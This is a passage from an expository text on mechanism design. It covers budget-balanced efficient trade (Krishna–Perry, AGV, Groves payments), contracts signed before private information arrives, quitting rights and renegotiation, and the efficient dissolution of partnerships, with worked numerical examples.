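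Voluntary participation limits each constant. It may not exceed the smallest value, over all of i's types, of Wᵢ minus what that type would get by staying out. Let mᵢ be this limit, which the worst-off type determines. A balanced budget requires the parties' average payoffs to add up to the average surplus W, so that nW − Σcᵢ = W. The constants must therefore sum to (n − 1)W, and this is possible exactly when

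Σ mᵢ ≥ (n − 1)W.

Krishna and Perry prove that this test is valid for types with several dimensions and for outside options that depend on type. When the test is met, they construct the mechanism by adding fixed fees to the AGV payments. Makowski and Mezzetti (1994), in *Bayesian and Weakly Robust First Best Mechanisms*, had already characterised the mechanisms that are efficient, voluntary at the interim stage and balanced in every case.

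For one buyer and one seller, the test adds the expected gain from trade when the buyer has its lowest value to the expected gain when the seller has its highest cost. The sum must be at least the average gain from trade. In the uniform example, both terms are zero and the average gain is 1/6, so the sum falls short by the familiar 1/6. If the seller's cost is instead uniform between 0 and 1 and the buyer's value is uniform between 2 and 3, each term is 1.5 and the average gain is 2, so the sum exceeds the average gain by 1.

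Now suppose that two divisions of a company want a machine that neither owns, and that their values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If one division has no use for the machine, the expected surplus is still 1/2. The two limits therefore add up to 1, which exceeds the average surplus of 2/3 (the average of the higher value), so the test succeeds. Under the AGV payments, the division with the higher value v gets the machine and pays the other (v² − w²)/2, where w is the other's value. If the values are 0.8 and 0.5, the payment is 0.195. A division with a value of zero expects to receive 1/6. Under VCG, the winner would pay 0.5, and neither division would receive that money.

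Krishna and Perry show that the test always succeeds if no party values any outcome below zero and nobody gets anything by staying out. A seller who owns the good fails the second condition because it can keep the good. Public projects fail because someone has to cover the cost. Suppose two residents value a bridge independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the bridge costs 1. A resident who values it at 0 expects no surplus, because the other's value alone never exceeds the cost. Both limits are zero, the average surplus is 1/6, and the shortfall is the same as in the uniform trading example.

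The test assumes that each party's possible types form a range without gaps. In Krishna and Perry's counterexample, one bidder's value lies between 0 and 3, and the other's lies either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. In a second-price auction, the designer can charge the second bidder an extra 1/6 whenever it reports a value in the upper range. A bidder with value 2 is then just indifferent between paying the charge and reporting a value of 1. If the gap were filled in, bidders with values slightly above the point where the charge starts would understate them to avoid it. Gaps between discrete types give the designer the same freedom to add charges, which sometimes makes efficient trade possible.

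### Balance on average and balance in every case

The test uses only average payments, but the resulting mechanism balances its budget for every combination of reports. In *A note on budget balance under interim participation constraints*, Börgers and Norman (2009) prove that requiring balance on average is equivalent to requiring it for every combination of reports when types are independent and parties decide whether to take part knowing only their own types.

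The conversion starts with a mechanism whose payments balance on average and takes two steps. The first step replaces each party's payment with the amount it would pay on average given its own report. This amount still varies with the party's type, so the second step divides the difference between it and its overall average equally among the other parties, as a credit or a charge. The payments now sum to zero in every case. If types are independent, the credits and charges a party receives from the others average zero whatever its own type, so its expected payment is unchanged for every report it could make. The conversion therefore preserves honest reporting and willingness to take part.

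Börgers and Norman interpret the result as an efficient allocation of risk. If a budget balances only on average, someone must absorb its surpluses and deficits. Parties with quasilinear utility can do this without being worse off because they care only about average amounts of money.

The same conversion works when an outsider pays a subsidy. In the uniform example, let the buyer pay 1/6 + (b² − s²)/2 and the seller receive 1/3 + (b² − s²)/2. Every type of buyer and seller has the same expected payoff as under VCG, so all are willing to take part. But the outsider now pays 1/6 every time, instead of an amount that varies between 0 and 1. Le and colleagues use this constant-deficit variant of AGV as a benchmark.

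In *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues prove that for any Bayesian mechanism, some dominant-strategy mechanism gives every type the same expected utility, provided utilities are linear in a one-dimensional, independent type. In the uniform example, Groves payments plus an entry charge of 1/12 for each party give every type the same expected utility as the AGV payments with the 1/4 fee. Honesty is then a dominant strategy and the budget balances on average, but it ranges from a surplus of 1/6 when there is no trade to a deficit of 5/6 when b = 1 and s = 0. Settling for Bayesian honesty here therefore only removes these swings in the budget and does not increase the expected gains from trade.

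### Other equilibria

Honest reporting is one equilibrium of the AGV mechanism, and there may be others. Suppose three housemates are deciding whether to get a dog. Each would either gain 1.2 or lose 1 from having one, with equal probability, so getting the dog is efficient if at least two of them want it. A housemate's report changes the decision only when the other two disagree, which happens half the time if they are honest. In that case the dog is worth 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 to those two together, so reporting "yes" instead of "no" raises a housemate's g by half of 0.2, or 0.1.

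Now suppose that all three always report "yes". A housemate who dislikes dogs and is the only one to report "no" still gets the dog and pays 0.1. Everyone therefore keeps reporting "yes", and they get the dog even if all three dislike it. The average gain to the group is 0.3, compared with 0.975 under honest reporting.

With only two parties, every equilibrium achieves the full surplus. In any equilibrium, each party does at least as well as it would by reporting honestly while the other keeps to its strategy. If we average both comparisons over all types and add them, the terms in which one party is honest and the other is not appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves the equilibrium surplus at least as large as the first best. So a buyer and a seller who have accepted the AGV payments cannot end up in an equilibrium without trade, as they can in the double auction.

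D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet prove that under Groves payments, any strategies that form an equilibrium for every combination of types lead to the same decision as honesty. The result holds for groups of any size, provided the total value is a smooth and strictly concave function of the decision. Their proof relies on honesty being a dominant strategy, so it does not carry over to the balanced payments.

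### Mistaken beliefs

The AGV mechanism's budget balances even if the designer has the wrong prior, because the transfers cancel by construction. But the incentive to report honestly depends on the prior being right. Suppose the designer believes that sellers' costs are uniform between 0 and 1, but they are actually uniform between 0 and 1/2 and the buyer knows it. A buyer with value b who reports r ≤ 1/2 gets the good with probability 2r and has an expected payoff of 2br − r²/2 minus a constant. The buyer's best report is the smaller of 2b and 1/2.

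A buyer with value 0.2 therefore reports 0.4. This raises the buyer's expected gain, before the constant, from 0.06 to 0.08, and the buyer sometimes gets the good when the seller values it more, at up to 0.4. Buyers with values above 1/2 report only 1/2, which is enough to guarantee them the good. If sellers keep reporting honestly, these misreports waste about 3.6% of the first-best gains. They have a larger effect on how the gains are divided. Buyers' reports bring sellers about 0.06 less on average than honest reports would, while the first-best gains average only 0.29.

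Under Groves payments, the same buyer would still report 0.2 whatever the designer believed. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet suggest that their assumption about beliefs could be justified if the parties' types were known to be drawn at random from a given probability distribution. A marketplace with long records of similar trades might come close to that, but a buyer and a seller negotiating over something unusual would have little to base a shared prior on.

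## Agreeing to the rules before private information arrives

Once a buyer and seller know their valuations, some types will refuse to take part under the AGV payments. If they sign before learning their valuations, each only needs to gain on average over the valuations it might have. With a balanced budget, these average gains add up to the expected gains from trade, which are largest when trade is efficient. A fixed fee between the two can divide this total in any proportion without changing what either reports. So if types are independent and trade is sometimes worthwhile, some fee makes signing worthwhile for both, whatever the distributions of their valuations.

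In the uniform example, the total expected gain from trade is 1/6. Without a fee, the AGV payments would give the seller 1/3 on average and the buyer −1/6, so the buyer would not sign. Cavallo (2011) points out in *Efficient Mechanisms with Risky Participation* that the plain AGV mechanism can fail in this way even at the ex ante stage. Any fee between 1/6 and 1/3 from seller to buyer makes both willing to sign, and a fee of 1/4 gives each side 1/12.

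The parties could also wait until they know their types and then use the best voluntary rule, which would give each of them about 0.070 instead of 0.083. Signing early therefore adds only about 0.013 each, although it adds more for distributions where the second best falls further below the first best. Both parties also risk learning after they sign that they expect to lose from the contract, as buyers below about 0.41 and sellers above about 0.59 do. In about 65% of cases at least one party would rather leave, so the contract has to be binding.

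### Early commitment with dominant strategies

Early commitment also helps to fund Groves payments, which make honesty each party's best choice whatever it believes about the other. Before the parties know their types, each will pay an entry charge of up to the whole average gain from trade, whereas once they know their types, any charge drives away the worst-off types. Charging both parties in advance can therefore raise up to twice the average gain, while the deficit to be covered is, on average, equal to that gain.

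Cavallo's mechanism charges each party the total gain from trade expected given the other's report. If the seller reports 0.4 and the buyer 0.7, the buyer pays 0.58, the seller receives 0.455 and the organiser keeps 0.125. Each party breaks even on average whatever the other's type, so before signing it needs beliefs only about its own future valuation. The organiser expects to keep the entire expected gain of 1/6. If the charges are a third lower, the buyer, the seller and the organiser each expect 1/18, but the organiser must contribute 1/3 when the buyer's value is 1 and the seller's cost is 0.

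Other charges can leave money with the parties without producing a deficit. The competitive pivot mechanism's charges included a deduction of 1/8 on each side to keep every type willing to take part, but parties who sign early do not need it. Without the deduction, when they trade, the buyer pays the seller's reported cost or 1/2, whichever is higher, and the seller receives the buyer's reported value or 1/2, whichever is lower. When they do not trade, the buyer pays any amount by which the seller's reported cost is below 1/2, and the seller pays any amount by which the buyer's reported value is above 1/2.

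| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Left with the organiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 (no trade) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 (no trade) | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

In the third row, the buyer pays 0.5 for a good it values at 0.4. A report below 0.2 would leave the buyer worse off, because it would pay 0.3 and get nothing. At signing, each party expects to gain 1/24 and the organiser expects to keep 1/12. If the organiser pays each party 1/24 at signing for the right to keep whatever is left over, the parties get the full gains from trade, and the organiser breaks even on average but can lose up to 1/12.

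Whether such a contract exists depends on the distributions. Jagadeesan and Tordjman (2025), in *Ex-Ante Individually Rational Trade*, showed that it does if the median buyer values the good at least as much as the median seller. Le and colleagues found the exact condition:

2 ∫ G(t)(1 − F(t)) dt ≥ ∫ min{1 − F(t), G(t)} dt.

The left side is the most the parties will pay on average, and the right side is the average gain from trade per buyer in the imaginary large market. The uniform example passes, with 1/3 on the left and 1/4 on the right. To see why the median condition is sufficient, take the price at which the same fraction q of buyers and sellers would trade. When the median condition holds, q is at least 1/2. At any other price, one of the fractions 1 − F(t) and G(t) is larger than q, so their product is at least half of the smaller fraction. Le and colleagues show that it is also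 enough for buyers to value the good, on average, at least as much as sellers do.

Neither condition is necessary. Suppose the buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the seller's cost is uniform between a and 1 + a. For any positive a, the seller's median and mean are higher than the buyer's, so both conditions fail, but the exact condition holds until a reaches 1/4. Beyond that point, the parties can still use the AGV payments or find an organiser who will accept an occasional deficit.

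Parties who dislike losses more than they like equal gains may refuse to sign even when their average gain is positive. Cavallo simulated trade among one seller and several buyers with uniform values, and adjusted the charges to make losses less of a deterrent. With five participants, all of them and the organiser would still sign if they weighed losses three times as heavily as gains. Tversky and Kahneman estimated from experiments that the typical weight is about 2.25. Under Cavallo's payments, honesty remains a dominant strategy for loss-averse parties, but under AGV it may no longer be their best choice.

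### Where an early stage exists

Someone who has owned and used a good for years usually knows what it is worth to them, so there may be no ex ante stage at which to sign an agreement. Such a stage is more common in joint projects and in markets for new goods. Cavallo's example is two software companies that decide to build a web technology two years before an Olympic Games, when neither can tell which of them will make better use of it. *The Ex Ante Incentive Compatible Core in Exchange Economies* (Forges, 2007) gives the example of Norway and Switzerland deciding whether to join a European Union research programme. The countries have statistics about likely applicants but do not yet know how good the laboratories and students will be.

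When business partners found a company, they often agree on how one may later buy out the other. Neither may know yet who will want to stay, and a court can enforce the clause years later. Insurance relies partly on the order of payment. Policyholders pay the premium before they know whether they will need to claim, so someone who has a healthy year cannot withhold it. The insurer pays claims later, and policyholders rely on courts and regulators to hold it to its promise.

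Companies typically agree to an arbitration clause when they sign a commercial contract, before any dispute exists. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries must, with limited exceptions, send parties with such a clause to arbitration and enforce the arbitrator's award. Reaching agreement is harder after a dispute has begun. *Conflict with Quitting Rights* models two parties in a dispute over an indivisible object, where one has private information and the payoffs from litigation depend on what the other believes. If either party can leave the negotiations at any stage, no settlement with a balanced budget can guarantee both of them their expected payoffs from litigation.

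Enforcement also has to bind whoever runs the mechanism. *Property Rights* (2023) considers a designer who cannot commit to the trading rules, which the designer or someone else will choose later. Someone who uses a resource may not invest in it if those rules might take away the gains. The designer can reduce this problem by giving the user a contract in advance, with rights to the resource that nobody can change later.

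### What the parties know when they sign

Parties rarely sign in complete ignorance, and even rough information can prevent agreement. Suppose the buyer in the uniform example already knows whether its value is above or below 1/2, while the seller knows nothing. With the fee of 1/4, a buyer whose value is below 1/2 expects to lose 1/24 and refuses. Raising the fee to 7/24 brings this buyer's expected gain to zero and leaves the seller with an expected gain of 1/24, so both sign.

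If the seller also knows which half of the range its cost is in, no fixed fee works, because a seller with bad news needs a lower fee and a buyer with bad news needs a higher one. Charging extra to a party that reports good news at signing does not raise enough money. If a buyer with bad news breaks even on average, one whose value turns out to be exactly 1/2 gains 1/12. A buyer with good news can claim bad news, later report a value of 1/2 and trade half the time, which gives it 1/12 + 1/8 = 5/24 on average. Buyers must therefore receive at least 5/48 on average over both kinds of news, and so must sellers. Together they need at least 5/24, but only 1/6 is available. An outsider would have to pay the remaining 1/24, which is a quarter of the subsidy required when both parties know their exact types.

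In larger groups, some members may prefer to make their own agreement. Forges mentions a public health scheme that people who are unlikely to be infected might refuse to join. With independent private values, AGV payments allow an agreement that no subgroup could improve on for all its members. But Forges, Mertens and Vohra constructed an economy in which, under every agreement, some subgroup could make all its members better off by breaking away. In their example, one participant becomes fully informed at the interim stage, and the value of the goods to one participant can depend on what another knows.

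### Rights to quit

Compte and Jehiel (2007), in *On Quitting Rights in Mechanism Design*, observe that people can often quit even after signing a contract. Most labour contracts, for example, let employees leave, while the law usually limits an employer's freedom to replace them.

If both the buyer and the seller may quit without penalty once they know their types, signing early achieves nothing. The contract combined with the right to quit is a mechanism with voluntary participation at the interim stage, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies. Trade can still be efficient if only one side may quit, but this is expensive for the other side. In the uniform example, every type of buyer is willing to stay if the seller pays the buyer a fee of 1/3. The buyer then expects the entire gain of 1/6, and the seller expects nothing.

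If parties can quit after the mechanism announces its decision, a party can lie and then quit if the result is bad. Honesty therefore has to be better than every combination of lying and quitting. Forges (1998), which studies one seller and several potential buyers, calls mechanisms that meet this condition veto-incentive compatible. It shows that they are equivalent to a class of equilibria in an extended double auction with communication. When either party may end up as the buyer or the seller, some mechanisms can be efficient and balanced without leaving anyone worse off ex post. Galavotti's *On Efficient Trading Mechanisms with Ex-Post Individually Rational Traders* gives a sufficient condition for this.

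A penalty for quitting can partly replace enforcement by a court. Under the equal-division version of the AGV payments, an honest party in the uniform example never loses more than 1/4. If each party deposits 1/4 with a third party at signing, and whoever quits forfeits the deposit to the other, an honest party has no reason to quit, even after the mechanism has announced its decision. A party also can't gain by lying and then quitting. For example, a buyer who values the good at 0 expects to lose 1/12 by being honest. If it reports 1/2 instead and quits whenever it would have to buy, it forfeits the deposit half the time, which costs it 1/8 on average. It gets back only 1/48 on average from the cases without trade, so its expected loss rises to 5/48. Similar calculations show that no other combination of type and report makes lying and quitting profitable. But each deposit is three times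 the gain that a party expects from the contract, so the scheme requires parties with money to spare.

### Renegotiation and durable rules

The parties may also change a contract by mutual consent. If a contract always gives the good to whoever values it most, they have no reason to trade again afterwards. Second-best rules can leave them with a reason. In the double auction, for example, a buyer who values the good at 0.6 offers 0.48 and a seller who values it at 0.4 asks for 0.52, so they do not trade. Both can infer from these offers that they could still gain from trading, so they will want to try again. If they expect a second attempt, they will make different offers the first time.

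Parties might also want to change the rule after they learn their types but before they use it. In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, Holmström and Myerson (1983) suppose that the parties then vote on replacing the agreed rule with an alternative, which they adopt only if the vote is unanimous. A rule is durable if, for every alternative, the vote has an equilibrium in which the parties always keep the agreed rule. Each voter must consider what would happen if everyone else voted for the change, so nobody opposes it just because they expect it to fail.

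In one of their examples, two people choose among decisions A, B and C. Each person has type a or b, all four combinations are equally likely, and no money changes hands.

| Decision | Person 1, type a | Person 1, type b | Person 2, type a | Person 2, type b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 0 | −8 |

The incentive-compatible rule with the highest expected total payoff selects B whenever person 2 has type b. If person 2 has type a, it selects A when person 1 has type a and C when person 1 has type b. If person 1 learns they have type a, they know the rule will produce A or B. Both people prefer A, so person 1 proposes choosing it immediately and person 2 agrees. If person 1 makes no such proposal, person 2 can infer that person 1 has type b. A person 2 of type a would then get C by reporting honestly, so they claim to have type b and get B instead.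 The rule is efficient among incentive-compatible rules but not durable.

An efficient trading contract with a balanced budget already yields the largest possible total gain for every pair of valuations, so no alternative can make both parties better off on average over the cases in which both would vote for it. For example, under the AGV payments with the 1/4 fee, a buyer who turns out to value the good at 0 expects to lose 1/12 and would pay up to that amount to cancel the contract. But the seller expects to receive 1/12 from such a buyer, so cancelling offers no joint gain.

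Even an unsuccessful proposal to change the AGV mechanism can disrupt it by revealing information. A seller who learns that the buyer values the good at 0 can report a cost just above 0, keep the good and collect almost 1/4. The parties can avoid this by submitting their reports before they can discuss changes. With Groves payments the order does not matter, because reporting the true cost remains the seller's best choice whatever the seller has learned about the buyer.

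## Shared ownership and the dissolution of partnerships

The theorem assumes that the seller owns the whole good, but many assets have several owners. Business partners who separate, couples who divorce and heirs who divide an estate often have to decide who keeps something they own together. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) proved that co-owners can often give the asset to whoever values it most, with a balanced budget and with every type willing to take part.

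### Why divided ownership lowers the rents

In their model, partner i owns a share rᵢ of an asset, and the n shares sum to 1. The partners' values for the whole asset are independent draws from the same distribution F, and each partner knows only its own value. A partner who values the whole asset at v values a share r at rv. Every partner has enough money to buy out the others. After learning its own value, any partner can refuse to take part and keep its share.

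Take two partners whose values are uniform between 0 and 1. Efficient dissolution gives the whole asset to a partner of value v with probability v, so on average this partner ends up with a share of v. If v is above r, the partner expects on balance to buy and is tempted to understate its value. If v is below r, it expects on balance to sell and is tempted to overstate. At v = r, it expects to end with the share it already has, and the two temptations cancel. This is the worst-off type, and it needs no information rent. For other types the rent builds up at a rate equal to the distance between v and r, which gives

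(v − r)²/2.

A sole owner can only sell and someone with no share can only buy, so their rents build up across the whole range of values and average 1/6 each. A half-owner's rent builds up from the middle of the range outwards and averages only 1/24. The expected gain from dissolving the partnership is 1/6 whatever the shares, because the asset is worth 2/3 on average to the partner who values it more and 1/2 on average under any initial split.

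With shares r₁ and r₂ that sum to 1, the two average rents add up to 1/3 − r₁r₂. The gains cover them if r₁r₂ is at least 1/6, which is the same as

r₁² + r₂² ≤ 2/3.

The larger share can therefore be at most 1/2 + √(1/12), or about 79%.

| Ownership | Average rents | Average gains | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 70/30 | 0.123 | 0.167 | 0.043 |
| 79/21 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 |
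| 90/10 | 0.243 | 0.167 | −0.077 |
| 100/0 | 0.333 | 0.167 | −0.167 |

The last row is the uniform example of bilateral trade, which requires a subsidy of 1/6. Giving the other party even a 10% stake cuts that subsidy by more than half.

### The general condition

With n partners, someone of value v has the highest value with probability F(v)ⁿ⁻¹. The worst-off type of partner i is therefore the value vᵢ* at which F(vᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹ = rᵢ. Let G = Fⁿ⁻¹, the distribution of the highest value among the other partners. Cramton and colleagues' theorem is that efficient dissolution is possible if and only if

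Σ [ ∫ (1 − F(u)) u dG(u) − ∫ F(u) u dG(u) ] ≥ 0,

where the sum covers all partners, the first integral runs from vᵢ* to the highest possible value and the second from the lowest possible value to vᵢ*. The left side is the total amount of money that the worst-off types can expect to receive when the budget balances. Each of them expects an unchanged share of the asset, so it will take part as long as it does not also expect to pay.

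For values that are uniform between 0 and 1, the condition becomes

Σ rᵢ^(n/(n−1)) ≤ n/(n + 1),

which for two partners is the inequality derived above. Cramton and colleagues calculate that 58% of all possible ownership splits satisfy it with two partners, 93% with four and 99% with six. The largest share that any one partner can hold rises more slowly, from 79% with two partners to 82% with twenty and 88% with two hundred.

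Someone who owns nothing but might buy the asset counts as a partner with a share of zero. Adding such a buyer to a two-person partnership makes efficient dissolution harder, because the buyer must also receive a rent. It is then possible only if the two owners' shares are no more unequal than about 70/30. One owner facing one buyer fails the condition, but two owners with half each, facing two buyers, just satisfy it, with 0.794 on the left side and 0.8 on the right.

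Equal shares satisfy the condition for any distribution, and sole ownership always violates it. Every split in between satisfies it for some distributions, though Cramton and colleagues' proof for very unequal splits uses a highly specialised distribution.

### The bidding game

Partners don't have to report their values to a coordinator. In Cramton and colleagues' game, they submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder gets the whole asset. Each partner pays its own bid and receives an equal part of every other partner's bid, so partner i pays

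bᵢ − (1/(n − 1)) Σ bⱼ, with the sum taken over every j except i.

Every partner pays its bid, whether it wins or loses. Suppose two partners have values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If a partner with value v raises its bid from what a partner with value w would bid to what one with value w + 0.01 would bid, its chance of winning rises by 0.01, which is worth 0.01v. In equilibrium, the increase in its bid must equal this gain when w = v. The bid therefore rises with value at a rate of v, so each partner bids v²/2.

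Suppose two equal partners value the asset at 0.8 and 0.4. They bid 0.32 and 0.08, so the first pays the second the difference, 0.24, for the second's half, which is the AGV payment. That half is worth 0.4 to the buyer and 0.2 to the seller, so the buyer gains 0.16 and the seller gains 0.04.

The prices treat all partners alike, which would drive away someone with a large share. A side payment before the bidding compensates them. Partner i receives

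∫ u dG(u), taken up to vᵢ*, minus the average of this quantity over all partners.

For two partners with uniform values, the side payment is (r₁ − r₂)/4. In a 70/30 partnership, the smaller owner pays the larger one 0.1. If the larger owner's value is 0.8 and the smaller owner's is 0.4, the larger owner then pays 0.24 in the bidding. Its net payment for the other 30% is 0.14, so it gains 0.10, while the smaller owner gains 0.02. The partners can make the side payment before they bid because it doesn't depend on their actual values, but the designer needs to know the distribution of values, F, to calculate it.

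Taking part is voluntary only at the interim stage, when partners know their own valuations but not each other's. If two equal partners value the asset at 0.61 and 0.60, the second gives up a half share worth 0.30 to them and receives about 0.006. Such losses may tempt partners to withdraw after they see the bids.

Simpler auctions reduce this problem. In those studied by Cramton and colleagues, the winner pays each of the others 1/n of a price between the two highest bids. If the price equals the winning bid, two equal partners with uniform values each bid two thirds of their value. The partner at 0.60 would then receive about 0.20, and neither partner could lose more than 1/6, whatever their values. The organiser doesn't need to know F, only the winner pays, and a group of bidders has less to gain by colluding. But these auctions ignore the initial shares, so they work only if no partner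 owns too much. In the uniform case, the limit is 57.7% with two partners, 5.54% with twenty and 0.511% with two hundred, so the shares in a large partnership must be almost equal.

### Buy–sell clauses

Many two-person partnerships agree in advance on a buy–sell clause, also called a shotgun clause or Texas shoot-out. One partner names a price, and the other decides whether to buy or sell at that price. The rule is similar to having one child cut a cake and the other choose a piece.

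Suppose again that the partners own half each and have uniform values. A proposer of value v who names a price p for the whole asset, so that half costs p/2, will buy if the other's value is below p and sell if it is above. The proposer's expected payoff is

p(v − p/2) + (1 − p)p/2 = pv + p/2 − p²,

which is highest at p = v/2 + 1/4. A proposer at 0.8 names 0.65, hoping to buy cheaply. If the other partner's value is 0.7, that partner buys, although the proposer values the asset more. A proposer at 0.2 expects to sell and names 0.35, which is above its value. The asset goes to the wrong partner one time in eight, but only when the two values are fairly close, so the clause still captures about 94% of the gains from dissolution.

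The clause divides those gains unevenly. The partner who chooses between buying and selling can never lose and gains 13/96 on average, compared with 2/96 for the proposer. Each partner would therefore prefer the other to name the price, which may delay a separation that both want.

Theory thus favours the auction over the clause in this setting. Kittsteiner, Ockenfels and Trhal (2012), in *Partnership dissolution mechanisms in the laboratory*, compared the clause with an auction in which the winner's bid sets the price. Standard theory explained many of the patterns they observed, but many subjects simply bid their valuations, especially under the clause, and the clause was at least as efficient as the auction. Naming one's own value as the price makes the clause efficient, because the other partner then buys exactly when that partner values the asset more. In the auction, honest bids can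 give the asset to the wrong partner if only some people make them. In the uniform example, a partner who values the asset at 0.6 and bids 0.6 beats a partner who values it at 0.8 and bids the theoretical 0.53.

*Dissolving an ambiguous partnership* (Oechssler and Roomets, 2023) found the opposite ranking in a different situation. A draw from an urn determined the asset's value after the partners had dealt with each other, and the subjects did not know the odds. Each subject used three procedures: free bargaining, the buy–sell clause and an auction of the kind that Cramton and colleagues studied. The auction was the most efficient, and free bargaining led to a surprising number of disagreements. Neither experiment tested the game with side payments, which is stronger in theory.

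A dissolution rule can also affect how partners behave during the partnership. In the model of *Partnership Dissolution, Complementarity, and Investment Incentives* (2004), a buy–sell clause leads partners either to invest too little and separate too often, or to separate efficiently but invest too much. A simple call option, which gives one partner the right to buy at a price fixed in advance, can implement the optimal contract.

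### Choosing the default

The default, or status quo, is what each party keeps if negotiations fail. In bilateral trade, the default gives the seller the whole good. If someone can choose the default, they can look for one that every type will be willing to leave.

Segal and Whinston (2011), in *A simple status quo that ensures participation (with application to efficient bargaining)*, found a default that makes every party willing to participate, in partnerships and many other settings. The default is a lottery over decisions, with the same probabilities as the decisions that the mechanism will produce. The result holds when types are independent, each party's value depends only on its own type, and fixed fees make each party's payments average zero. A party could then ignore its true type and report one drawn at random from the distribution of its types. It would face the same lottery as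 under the default and pay nothing on average. Honest reporting is at least as good for the party as this random report, so participating is at least as good as the default.

If utility is linear in shares of the asset, a fixed share can replace the lottery. Partners whose values come from the same distribution are equally likely to value the asset most, so the default gives them equal shares. If one partner's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the other's is distributed like the higher of two such draws, the second partner values the asset more two thirds of the time. A default that gives that partner two thirds of the asset therefore makes efficient dissolution possible.

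Other defaults can do the same. According to *Asymmetric partnerships* (2012), efficient dissolution is possible whenever all partners' worst-off types have the same value, and some set of shares always makes these values equal. In the example just given, those shares are about 38% and 62%, and both worst-off types have a value of 0.618.

To prove this, let v* be the common worst-off value and M the highest value among the partners. The total surplus is then M, and Krishna and Perry's test compares (n − 1) times that surplus with the amount the partners can be charged. That amount is the sum of the highest values that result from replacing each partner's value in turn with v*, minus the value of the worst-off types' initial shares, which is v* in total. The highest value is still at least M when the replaced partner is not the one at M, and at least v* when it is. The sum is therefore at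 least (n − 1)M + v*, and subtracting v* leaves at least (n − 1)M.

Because this holds for every combination of values, not only on average, the partners can use Groves payments without ever running a deficit. With two equal partners and uniform values, v* = 1/2. If their values are 0.8 and 0.4, the first pays the second 0.25. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the first pays 0.35, the second receives 0.25, and the organiser keeps 0.10. Reporting values honestly is a dominant strategy, but the organiser keeps 1/12 on average, which is half the gain from dissolving the partnership.

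The shares that make dissolution possible can be extremely unequal when the partners' distributions differ greatly. Loertscher and Wasser (2019), in *Optimal structure and dissolution of partnerships*, explain how to find the best shares. If one partner's worst-off type has a higher value than another's, moving a small share from the first to the second relaxes the first partner's participation constraint by more than it tightens the second's. With identical distributions, equal shares are always among the best, whether the designer wants efficiency, revenue or a mixture. Loertscher and Wasser suggest that this helps explain why fifty-fifty partnerships are so common, since founders can choose equal shares without knowing how much money a later dissolution will have to raise.

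When the partners' valuations come from different distributions, those who are likely to value the asset more should usually own more of it if the aim is efficiency. If revenue matters enough, however, they may need to start with no share at all. Loertscher and Wasser give the example of a start-up whose founders intend to sell it to a large company that initially owns none of it.

Who controls the asset can matter as much as who owns it. *Efficient Dissolution of Partnerships and the Structure of Control* studies partnerships whose value, if they continue, may depend on what all the partners know. It shows that no mechanism can efficiently dissolve a two-person partnership in which one partner has complete control. More generally, when one partner's information affects the asset's value to another, even equal shares may not make efficient dissolution possible.

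### More than one asset

Dividing ownership does not always help when there are several assets. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) study two parties and two different assets, where each party has a private value for either asset alone and for the pair. The assets are complements if the pair is worth more than the two assets' separate values added together, and substitutes if it is worth less.

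| Initial ownership | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| One party owns both assets | Efficiency impossible | Efficiency possible |
| Each party owns one asset | Efficiency possible | Efficiency impossible |

Two patents may be almost worthless separately but valuable together. If each party owns one, neither gives up much by entering a mechanism that awards both to whoever values the pair more. The problem then resembles that of the two company divisions that want a machine neither owns. If one party owns both patents, it is in the position of the seller in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. If the patents are substitutes, a party that owns both may have little use for the second, so it gives up less by taking part.

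"Possible" here means possible for suitable distributions, not for all of them. Figueroa and Skreta also allow a party to be worse off with both assets than with one, as when a patent carries maintenance fees, an assumption they say is important for some of their results. When the two assets are identical, efficiency can be possible if each party owns one but is never possible if one party owns both.

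### When ownership is already fixed

When two people negotiate, one of them usually already owns the good. That owner cannot escape the theorem by first selling half of the good to the buyer and then dissolving the partnership. The two steps form a single mechanism that begins with sole ownership, so the theorem applies to the whole procedure if both parties already know their values. Segal and Whinston's *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining* extends this kind of impossibility to a wide class of property rights. One condition for this result is that some type can stay out without changing the efficient allocation, as a seller with the highest possible value can. A half-owner has no such type, because the efficient allocation always gives it either the whole asset or none.

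The choice of default is therefore most useful before ownership is settled, as when founders divide the shares of a new company. Cramton and colleagues began from a US Federal Communications Commission plan to award mobile-telephone licences by lottery. Before the draw, each of n applicants in effect owned 1/n of a licence, so they could have agreed to allocate it efficiently through the bidding game. After the draw, the winner would be the sole owner, and resale could no longer guarantee efficiency.

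Mistakes in allocating ownership can last for decades. Loertscher and Wasser cite research by Bleakley and Ferrie on land in Georgia, where the size of the original parcels predicted the size of farms almost one-for-one for 50 to 80 years, and the effect took 150 years to disappear. Private information is only one possible cause of such delays, alongside legal and other costs.

Partners whose shares are fixed can instead commit to dissolution terms before they learn their values. Le and colleagues prove that if all partners' values come from the same distribution, partners who commit this early can use Groves payments to dissolve the partnership without a deficit, whatever their initial shares.

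Partners who already know their values and whose shares are too unequal must accept some inefficiency or find a subsidy. For any initial shares, *(Almost) Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (2016) gives a budget-balanced, voluntary mechanism in which honesty is a dominant strategy and the final allocation achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible value. This guarantee can be easy to meet because it counts the full value of the asset, not just the gains from trade. In the uniform example, partners who do nothing already achieve 75%. Loertscher and Wasser derive the second-best rule for any given shares. It compares the partners' values after correcting them for information rents, and it treats all values near a partner's worst-off type alike, which gives up some less valuable transfers to save on rents.

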